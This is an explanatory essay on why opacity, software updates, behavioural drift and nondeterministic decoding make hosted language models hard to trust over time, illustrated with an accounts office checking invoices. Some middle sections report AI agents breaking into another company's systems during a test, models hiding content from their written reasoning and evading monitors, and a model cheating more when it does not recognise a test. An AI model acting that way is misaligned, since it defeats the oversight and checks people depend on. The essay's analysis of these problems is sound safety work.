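# Why opacity, software updates and behavioural drift make learned AI systems hard to trust over time

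## What justifies relying on a system that worked before

A learned system is a computer system whose behaviour comes mainly from parameters, which are numbers fitted to data, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the best-known example. Training adjusts billions of parameters until the model predicts text well, and those parameters then determine what it writes. Software that keeps a car in its lane or flags a suspicious shadow on an X-ray is often learned too. People come to rely on such systems much as they do on other tools. They try one on a few tasks, and when it does well, they use it for more and check it less. Whether that is reasonable depends on how well past performance predicts performance on the next task. Reliability engineers worked on that question for decades before language models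 existed.

Few people run a large language model on their own machine. They send a request to an endpoint, the named address through which a provider offers a hosted model, and the answer depends on a good deal more than the model. The serving stack is everything between the request and the answer. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, and Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, give overlapping lists of its parts:

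- the weights, which are the model's fitted parameters;
- the system prompt, standing instructions that the provider or an app developer places ahead of the user's own words;
- retrieval and tools, which fetch documents or other data and add them to the request;
- filters, separate programs that screen requests and answers for misuse;
- decoding settings, which control among other things how much chance enters the choice of each word;
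- routing, the step that sends a request to one model or machine rather than another;
- the caches, serving software and hardware underneath.

A provider can change any of these without changing the name. Some names are aliases, which the provider may point at newer versions. Others are snapshots, which carry a date and should stay fixed. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the service composes its configuration when the request arrives, so two people using the same name may reach different configurations even at the same moment.

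### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean an attitude, an action or a property of the thing trusted. Researchers also mix up these meanings, as Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues complain in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023). *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review usually taken as the starting point, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person reach a goal when the person is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as acting on the machine's output or leaving it in control. Either can easily occur without the other. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it, while an overworked operator may rely on an aid without trusting it much.

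Trustworthiness is a property of the machine. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) adopts a definition of it as a system's "real competency" to perform its functions, given its authority and the consequences of what it might do.

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and leads to misuse. They cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Distrust falls short of the system's capabilities and leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Because accidents like the grounding result from relying on a system, not just from trusting it, some researchers apply the idea of calibration directly to behaviour.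 Mehrotra and colleagues describe an early study that defined calibration as the relation between user reliance and system reliability. By that definition, trust is calibrated when people rely on a system neither more nor less than its dependability on the task warrants.

Lee and See add a refinement that matters a great deal for systems that change. Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment. Without it, a user whose trust was well calibrated on Monday can be overtrusting on Tuesday without having changed their mind about anything, because the system got worse overnight. (How fast users do adjust is a question for experiments.)

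Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that can support trust: performance (what the system has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A user of a learned system knows very little about how it works. Knowing the designers' purpose helps, but trust still rests mostly on performance, and Lee and See report that trust based on only one kind of information can be fragile.

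### What a track record supports

Suppose an accounts office tests a hosted model by asking it for the total due on each of 300 invoices, and a clerk checks every answer by hand. All 300 are right. How often might the model still fail?

If the system fails on each invoice with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* ≈ 0.99%, so the office can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. More generally, after *n* independent trials without a failure, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, derives the 3 by taking logarithms in the equation, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse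 events that have not yet occurred*, urged fellow surgeons who were reporting series of operations with no deaths to use the rule, and gave it as valid for *n* above 30.

The 1% is an upper limit, and the true error rate could be zero. But if the office handles 1,000 invoices a month and stops checking, it cannot rule out ten wrong totals a month. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 would take 3,000 trials without an error. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) make the same point in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If a program has run for some period without failing, and the observer knows nothing else about it, there is an even chance that it will fail before it has run for that long again.

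Even this modest result depends on assumptions. Zhao lists them for the simplest case: the configuration stays fixed, the test cases come from the same mix of demands as future use, the trials are independent, and whoever judges the answers judges them correctly. Take the judging for granted (in practice nobody should). What remains comes to three conditions for getting from "it worked before" to "it will work now":

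1. It is the same system. The *p* that the clerk's 300 checks bound belongs to one configuration.
2. The tasks are comparable. Next month's invoices resemble the tested ones, in kind and in how often each kind turns up.
3. The system responds to them in a stable way. Its chance of getting a given task right does not move about from one occasion to the next.

Stability in this sense does not require identical answers. A system that fails at random on 1% of invoices is quite predictable in bulk, and the randomness does not make 300 trials a worse measure of its failure rate. Random failure does undermine the inference users make most often, that because the system read a supplier's invoice correctly last week, nobody needs to check the same invoice today. The number of trials can also mislead if half the invoices share a layout or many requests share a cache, because the outcomes are then correlated.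 As Zhao notes, 2,000 such responses can hold far less information than 2,000 independent ones.

### How conventional engineering secures the conditions

Conventional software fails too. But its engineers have built up ways of knowing whether an old result still applies.

Engineers use fixed versions to establish that a system is still the same one. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice any alteration to the file changes it. Ristea and Mavroudis describe how hashes, version pinning and reproducible builds (the same source always yields an identical program) tie a security finding to the exact software it was about. Safety engineers treat evidence the same way. Hobbs and colleagues explain that NASA qualifies a flight design once, however many units it builds, but only "as long as the design does not change". Safety standards also allow a proven-in-use argument,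 which formally presents a component's track record as evidence, but Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, hold that a component with its bugs fixed usually has to count as a different component. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) proposes labelling each item of evidence with the versions of everything that went into it, so that a simple search finds the items a change has made out of date.

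A frozen, deterministic program is stable because it does the same thing every time it gets the same input in the same state, so a test that passes today will pass tomorrow. Programmers can also guarantee the same result for different inputs that mean the same thing. Zhao's example is a calculator that ignores spaces, so it gives the same answer to "17+25" and "17 + 25". There is no such guarantee that a language model will respond the same way to two equivalent wordings of a request.

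When code is inspectable, an engineer can read which parts a repair changes and can sometimes argue that the old evidence for the other parts still holds. Littlewood and Strigini accept this kind of argument only where designers have kept the interactions among parts simple and well understood.

Keeping the tasks comparable has always been harder, because the tasks come from outside the system. Schäbe and Braband examine two disasters. One involved Ariane 5, which reused a guidance subsystem from the Ariane 4 rocket with the same software. Engineers cut back on testing because the subsystem had a good record. On the first flight, in June 1996, the new rocket followed a different trajectory with greater horizontal acceleration. This produced a number that the old code could not convert, and the main and backup computers both crashed.

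The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. One of its faults had been in the code from the start but appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, and operators could type that fast only after practice. On Schäbe and Braband's rough assumptions, the machines had given some 50,000 treatments before the first accident. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about one failure in 17,000 treatments for that record. The six accidents in the roughly 100,000 treatments up to January 1987 match that rate, so the clean record was never good evidence that the machine was safe enough.

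### How much of the record survives a change

Suppose the provider replaces the model that the accounts office tested. The 300 clean invoices count fully as evidence for the new one only if somebody can show that the two versions are equivalent on invoices, or at least that the new one is no worse. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate the worst case when the assessor is not certain of this. If the old system's failure rate is *p*, and the assessor has confidence *c* that the new one is no worse, the highest expected failure rate compatible with those beliefs is 1 − *c*(1 − *p*). If *p* is known to be 1%, which is generous to the office, and *c* is 90%, the result is 10.9%. Nearly all of it comes from the 10% of doubt, because the worst case assumes that a worse system fails every time. That assumption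 is deliberately harsh, and failure-free tests of the new version bring the figure down. Still, a long record for the old version is weak evidence for the new one unless there is also strong evidence about how the two compare.

Evidence from past operation can lose most of its value when only the operating conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving with its software unchanged. In its example, if an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software changes for later work.

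Comparing versions has always been hard, even for conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that no convincing measure of similarity between software products existed, and that a bad fix could do unlimited damage. But an engineer who has both programs can at least compare them directly. The accounts office can't, because it has neither the old weights nor the new ones. It can test another 300 invoices, but only if it has reason to think the system has changed.

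### Where learned systems break the conditions

Updates break the condition that the system is still the same one. Providers announce some updates, but others are silent changes, made without telling users or changing the system's name. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, audited four hosted models for bias in September 2025 and went back to them a year later. The providers had retired two, and a third was no longer available through the route used for the audit. The fourth was still available under its old identifier, but its pattern of bias was significantly different.

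Behavioural drift is change over time in how a system handles comparable tasks, whether or not anyone has updated it. Without an update, the cause is often a change in the system's input, such as new kinds of document, longer conversations or notes stored from earlier sessions. The task looks the same to the user, but the input is no longer comparable to the tested ones. Run-to-run variability, in which the same system produces different outcomes when given the same task again, violates the condition that the response be stable.

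Opacity is the inability of users, and often of developers, to tell from a system's internals what it will do or why. It removes the usual ways of noticing that one of the conditions has failed, though it breaks none of them by itself. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) followed several chatbots daily. In late September, the provider Mistral moved the account used in the study to a new interface, which users saw mainly as a renamed menu option. After the move, the chatbot's comments on presidential actions nearly tripled in length, its average score for those actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and its stated confidence dropped.

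Someone who sees only that the answers have changed also cannot tell which condition has failed, since either the system or the questions may have changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) checked 40 models that should have stayed frozen and found a stable answer length in only 8. The answers of one dated GPT-4 snapshot shrank by about 4% a month. The paper takes such trends as a sign that something in the serving stack changed, which is plausible, but people's questions also change over time, and controls for prompt length and language catch only part of that.

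## Opacity: why looking inside does not yet replace testing

If the accounts office could look inside a model and see how it handles invoices, it would not have to infer this from 300 clean checks, and it could look again after an update. Secrecy, lack of skill, and the scale and form of learned models each help prevent this. The sociologist Jenna Burrell drew these distinctions in *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), and they matter here because the remedies differ.

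Providers choose to keep a model's weights and system prompt secret, either to protect their business or to make misuse harder. They could publish both, and they could announce every change to the serving stack. Education can remedy a lack of skill. Most people cannot read program code, let alone the code that trains and runs a neural network, but an office can hire someone who can. The opacity that comes from a model's scale and form is a harder problem. Several companies publish the weights of their models for anyone to download, but an expert who downloads them still has to run the model to find out what it will do with a given invoice.

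### Why nobody can review parameters like code

When a programmer changes the tax rate in conventional accounting software, a reviewer can compare the old and new lines and search for every part of the program that uses the rate. The code works as a specification of what the program will do because programmers wrote it in terms that other programmers understand.

A language model processes an invoice by turning the text into long lists of numbers and passing them through dozens of layers, each of which combines its inputs with parameters. It has no line of code for the tax rate. Its ability to find the total depends on many parameters at once, and many of those also help with other tasks. This ability developed during training, without anyone programming it, as repeated small adjustments to the parameters reduced the error on the training examples. If the provider trains the model further,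 a comparison of the old and new files may show billions of tiny differences. The comparison is exact, but a reviewer can't tell from it whether the model still reads invoices correctly.

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) give a more precise account of this kind of opacity. They write about computer simulations, such as models of epidemics, and start from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a process is opaque to a person who does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". They take these elements to be the steps that would justify believing the result. To know the steps, a person must have access to them and be able to check them all in a finite time. The opacity is essential when human limits make this impossible.

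Anyone can inspect published weights, but there are too many for a person to survey. Reading a billion parameters at one a second would take 32 years, and large models have many times that number. Size alone does not make a system opaque, though. Durán and Formanek point out that someone who knows a computer's circuits and writes a very short program in machine code can justify every step of its execution, because they can rely on a circuit once they have understood it. Engineers handle large programs in a similar way, by dividing them into modules and relying on a description of each. Modules also hide details, so even conventional software is never fully transparent. Training a network, however, does not produce descriptions of its parts, so a reviewer who wanted to argue that an update did not change how a model reads invoices would first have to find out which parts of the network do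 this.

### Explanations added afterwards

Because the model is hard to read, developers often add a tool to explain it. This may be a second, simpler model that imitates the original, or a program that highlights the parts of the input that most affected the output.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation that works by imitating a black box model must be wrong in some cases, because an imitation that always matched the original would make the original unnecessary. If the imitation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it misdescribes the model in the other 10% of cases, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

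Even when two models give the same outputs, they may reach them in different ways. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history both correlate with race in the data, so COMPAS may depend on race only through those two factors. Maps that highlight which regions of an image a classifier counted as evidence can also mislead. For one classifier, the map for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

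*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether imperfect explanations can still help people decide when to rely on an AI. Participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. The study covered few tasks and used an older generation of AI. If the effect holds more widely, it is a problem for systems that change, because an explanation that is just as persuasive after a harmful update would discourage the checks that could reveal the harm.

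### The model's written reasoning

Many current language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks more promising than an explanation from a second model because the model itself writes it while working towards the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper with authors from several AI laboratories, recommends monitoring it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. The paper also warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that the opportunity to monitor it this way may be fragile.

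A model's written reasoning may not mention what drove its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the options. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models are now well out of date, and the rates for current ones may be quite different.

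The other difficulty is that models depend less and less on writing their steps down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of them are weakening faster than the institute had expected. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was able in the tests to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take about six minutes.

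Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use without being asked. It also found that recent models more often got past a monitor that was given only their actions.

Reading a total off an invoice is far easier than solving a competition problem, so a current model may have found the total without using the reasoning it prints beside it. The clerk may still catch an error in that reasoning, such as a delivery charge counted twice. But if the reasoning looks fine, the clerk has learned little about how the model found this total, and even less about how it will find the next one.

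### Tools for reading internal activity

Interpretability research tries to work out what a network is computing from its parameters and its internal activity, the numbers that pass through the layers while it produces an answer. For years, the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, aimed to explain a network fully by breaking it into understandable components and describing how they interact. A reviewer would need roughly that kind of explanation to treat an update like a change to code.

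*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on 3 December that the team has shifted to work likely to help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. A complete account of how models work has proved difficult to reach, and the need for usable methods has grown, partly because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier, moving away from what *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) calls "ambitious reverse-engineering".

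The teams do have tools that translate some of the internal activity into words. One is the Jacobian lens, which lists concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. A Jacobian is a table that records how much a small change to each number at one point in the computation would change each number further along. The lens averages such tables over many positions in many texts into a single translation rule for each layer. Some positions contribute so much noise that they corrupt the average. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe an improved version that sorts the activity into clusters, computes a separate table for each, and gives little or no weight to the clusters that translate badly. It also filters out spurious words at the end. In their tests, this version better revealed the intermediate results that a model used in its reasoning. Because the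 tables come from one model's parameters, a new model needs a new lens, and somebody has to check that the new lens works.

Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into ordinary sentences. These are easier to read than a list of words, but the translator is itself a learned system, so it is opaque too. Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools that turn activity into text. According to Lindsey, they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

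Investigators cannot always use such tools. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done. They had about 1,300 transcripts and the messages the agents had left for one another. They could not run the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. The word "interpretability" does not appear in METR's 91-page report. Better access might not have helped much. Henry quotes the DeepMind team's view that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which include long tasks by agents in complex environments.

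Even a tool that works well gives stronger evidence of danger than of safety. Henry's *Whatever the Odds* (2026) quotes Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team, who is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, in which a model's aims differ from those its developers intended, "but failure to do so tells us little". A provider that finds a dangerous pattern in a new version has good reason to hold it back. If it finds none, the version may be safe or the tool may have missed something, so the provider still has to test.

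### When a model recognises the test

Testing also has a weakness, because a model may respond differently when its input looks like a test. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". This ability does no harm if the model behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test, a property that cheema (2026) calls "evaluation invariance" in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. If the model's behaviour does change, the test tasks are not comparable to real ones, however closely they match in subject and difficulty.

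Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, shows a great deal of evaluation awareness. In AISI's tests, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic used a narrower measure. An investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% depends on how well the tools read the internal activity. As cheema complains, it also doesn't show which way the choices shifted or by how much, which is what a user would most want to know.

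Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. In a small experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into taking a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line at the top of the prompt saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the figure only from 57% to 53%.

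peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. It covers one environment and one added line, which peralice picked as the most telling of the prompt changes from an earlier post. But the rest of the post gives some reason to take it seriously. On a wider set of such environments, Fable 5.2 had cheated so rarely that peralice wondered whether Anthropic had solved the problem. Then it cheated on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws but no deliberately planted trap.

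Suppose a provider runs 300 trials of a new version and sees no misconduct. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the misconduct rate, but only for situations like those in the trials. If misconduct were five times as common in real use, which is roughly the ratio in peralice's experiment, the limit there would be about 5%. Another 3,000 trials of the same kind would lower the 1% limit but would not reduce the fivefold difference between the trials and real use.

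Models are most likely to recognise staged tests of conduct, because a scenario that invites misbehaviour tends to look contrived. The accounts office has less of this problem because its clerk checks the model's answers to real invoices afterwards, and the request contains no clue that anyone will check. A model also has less reason to behave differently under observation when it is doing a routine task than when it is choosing between an honest method and a shortcut.

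### Reliability without explanation

For most users, then, the case for relying on a language model rests on its past performance. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether that is enough.

Durán and Formanek hold that scientists may believe the results of a simulation they cannot inspect in full, provided that the simulation is reliable. They build on process reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer cannot explain how the process works. Goldman illustrates the idea with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made a good cup today, the next cup will probably be good too, whereas one lucky cup from a bad machine gives no reason to expect another.

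But they need reasons for thinking it reliable, and Durán and Formanek name four sources:

- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that the results match measurements;
- robustness analysis, which looks for results on which differently built models agree;
- a history of successes and failures with the methods used;
- expert knowledge.

They give verification and validation more weight than expert judgement, which can be idiosyncratic. Their example of robustness is a pair of epidemic models with very different structures. The two agreed closely on when an epidemic in Italy would peak, and differed by 5% to 10% on the share of people affected.

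Some philosophers of medicine reach the same conclusion from the history of treatment. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and lithium for half a century without knowing how it affected mood. Plausible explanations have also led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of the disease implied that removing more tissue would make cancer less likely to return, and only clinical trials showed that the theory was false. If an opaque system diagnoses better than an interpretable one, insisting on the interpretable one leaves some patients undiagnosed. These philosophers therefore favour careful testing on the specific task, with further audits as conditions change. Critics reply that a less accurate system may sometimes do patients more good if clinicians can interpret it.

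Rudin denies that people usually have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. When the data consist of meaningful, well-organised variables, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped far more, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. COMPAS, which is used to predict re-arrest, needs more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, over half the forms will contain a mistake. A three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts re-arrest equally well. Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had not yet come across a high-stakes application that required a complete black box.

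Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that a neural network trained on hospital records had ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real because hospitals typically sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. But a hospital that used the ranking to decide who could go home would have withheld that treatment. A test on past records would have confirmed the ranking, while a simpler model with a visible weight for asthma lets a doctor see the problem and correct it. Defenders of opaque models answer that the network was right about patients under standard care, and that the mistake would be using it for a question nobody had tested. That is a fair answer, but it depends on someone noticing when the question has changed.

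Trust based on a track record depends just as much on the system staying the same. Goldman says the espresso machine has to remain "at one's disposal". Durán and Formanek accept that researchers revise their simulations all the time, but they expect a simulation to settle at some point rather than undergo "constant tinkering". A hosted language model may never settle. In that case, their argument supports relying on the version with the track record but gives little support for relying on its replacement.

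A defender could argue that the reliable system is perhaps the provider's whole process of training, testing and release, which produces one dependable version after another. Durán and Formanek leave some room for this, since they think that methods carry a track record from one model to the next. But each update then counts as a single trial. If ten updates in a row have done no harm to the office's invoices, the chance that the next one will do harm could still be as high as 26%, by the calculation behind the rule of three. Even that figure assumes that the updates are comparable and that the office tested after every one.

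So demonstrated reliability can justify relying on a system that nobody can explain, but it needs to be demonstrated again whenever the system changes in a way that could affect the task. Rudin's remedy copes with change much better where it is available. If somebody altered one of the three rules for predicting re-arrest, a defence lawyer could see the difference in a minute. No readable model can yet do most of what people use language models for, but some jobs can be split between a language model and a readable program. The accounts office could have the language model copy the figures from each invoice, then use a short conventional program to flag any invoice whose items do not add up to the total. The program would miss some errors, such as a figure copied correctly from the wrong invoice. But the office can read the program, which will work the same way whichever version of the model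 supplied the figures.

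## Different responses to the same task

The short program that checks the accounts office's totals always gives the same result for the same figures, but the language model that copies the figures may not copy them the same way each time. A clerk could upload one invoice twice in an afternoon, with nothing changed in between, and get two different totals. Some of this variation occurs because most chatbots choose their words partly at random. The rest is a side effect of how providers run models on shared hardware, and it remains when a developer switches the randomness off.

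### How chance enters the choice of words

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and *T* is the temperature, which developers can often set. The serving software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

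Suppose three tokens have scores of 5, 3 and 1, and all the others score too low to matter. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Raising the temperature to 2 evens them out to 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, while lowering it to 0.5 gives the top token 98.2%. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%. The formula would divide by zero at a temperature of exactly zero, so at that setting software always picks the top-scoring token. Researchers call this greedy decoding.

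At a low temperature, some models answer more consistently than others. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) used three models to predict how people with given backgrounds would answer two survey questions, and repeated each request ten times at a temperature of 0.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always repeated their answers. Their agreement across runs was at least 0.97, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.77 on one question and 0.60 on the other.

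Developers can sometimes also fix the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random draws, so that a repeated request gets the same draws. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, fixing the seed controls only the sampling, so the scores themselves can still differ.

### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

Hosted models often produce different text for the same request, even with greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes this mainly to a combination of rounding and server traffic.

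Computers keep only a limited number of digits. A computer that kept three would store 1,230 + 23.4 as 1,250, dropping the remaining 3.4. The result of a long sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. In floating point, the standard format for such numbers, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0 because the 0.1 is lost when the computer adds it to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. When the lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals.

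To save time, a server processes several users' requests in one batch. The lab found that a language model's answers vary mainly because the size of this batch changes with traffic. A common explanation had been that the model runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which perform many additions at once, in an order that depends on which part of the chip finishes first. The lab found this explanation mostly wrong. When it ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, it got the same result down to the last bit.

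*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how batch size can affect the order in which a chip adds numbers. For example, a chip with two processors might need to add four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, for each request. If only one request is waiting, one processor adds *a* and *b* while the other adds *c* and *d*, and the chip then adds the two results. If four requests are waiting, both processors can stay busy without splitting a request, so each takes whole requests and adds the four numbers in turn. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but rounding can make the last digits of their results differ. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

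Such a small difference matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the hardware settings changed but the request did not. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%. Once the two texts differ by a word, every later step builds on different text, so the answers can drift far apart.

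Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

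Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, but the same mechanism can also change whether an answer is right. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always with greedy decoding. One reasoning model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. The competition has only 30 problems, so three more or fewer correct answers move the score by 10 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. Reasoning models varied more than the others on the competition problems, probably because they write thousands of tokens before answering, which creates more chances for near-ties. Using 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones removed nearly all the variation.

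### What it costs to get identical answers

Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting the small programs, called kernels, that do the arithmetic on the GPU. The new kernels add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With them, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. The fix made the server slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds without the fix, 55 with its first version and 42 with an improved one.

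Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. The slowdown can be much larger for large models under heavy load, where Zhao, Yang and colleagues measured drops of up to 74% in the number of tokens a server could produce. *LLM-42* (2026) adds that one customer's request for repeatable output slows down everyone else in the batch. In its test, a single such request cut the server's output by 56%. It suggests that this may be why engineers use deterministic serving mostly for debugging.

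Some methods are faster than batch-invariant kernels. CoRun keeps the standard kernels but always gives them a batch of the same size, filling empty places with dummy entries, and it processes each new prompt separately. For a batch of 32 requests, one step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 32.6 with CoRun and 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels. CoRun's guarantee covers only a fixed model on fixed hardware and software, so the answers may change again if the provider moves the model to another kind of GPU or just updates the kernels.

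A setting labelled "deterministic" may not make a model's results fully repeatable. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the special modes that two popular serving programs, SGLang and vLLM, offer for this purpose. They checked whether the scores for the next token still matched exactly when they varied the batch, the way the server split up long prompts and its reuse of earlier work. With the model Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations matched every time. With Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every category of test. A mismatch in the scores does not always change the text, and the modes usually reduced the number of mismatches. vLLM's documentation page, *Batch invariance*, describes the feature as under active development. Qin and colleagues also built a serving program with a machine-checked proof that these variations cannot affect the scores, and it passed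 all 5,488 of their comparisons across seven models.

The accounts office will probably see little of this variation on clean invoices. When a total is clearly printed, the correct digits should score far above the alternatives, so a rounding difference will not change their order. A near-tie is more likely when a digit is smudged or when two figures could each be the total.

### The same request in different words

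Even a deterministic server guarantees the same answer only for the same prompt. If one clerk writes "What is the total due?" and another writes "How much do we owe on this?", the model receives different inputs.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much wording matters for 13 models on four sets of factual and mathematical questions. They had a language model reword each question and filtered out rewordings that changed the meaning. People checked about 1,250 pairs of original and reworded questions and agreed in 92% to 98% of cases that the two had the same meaning.

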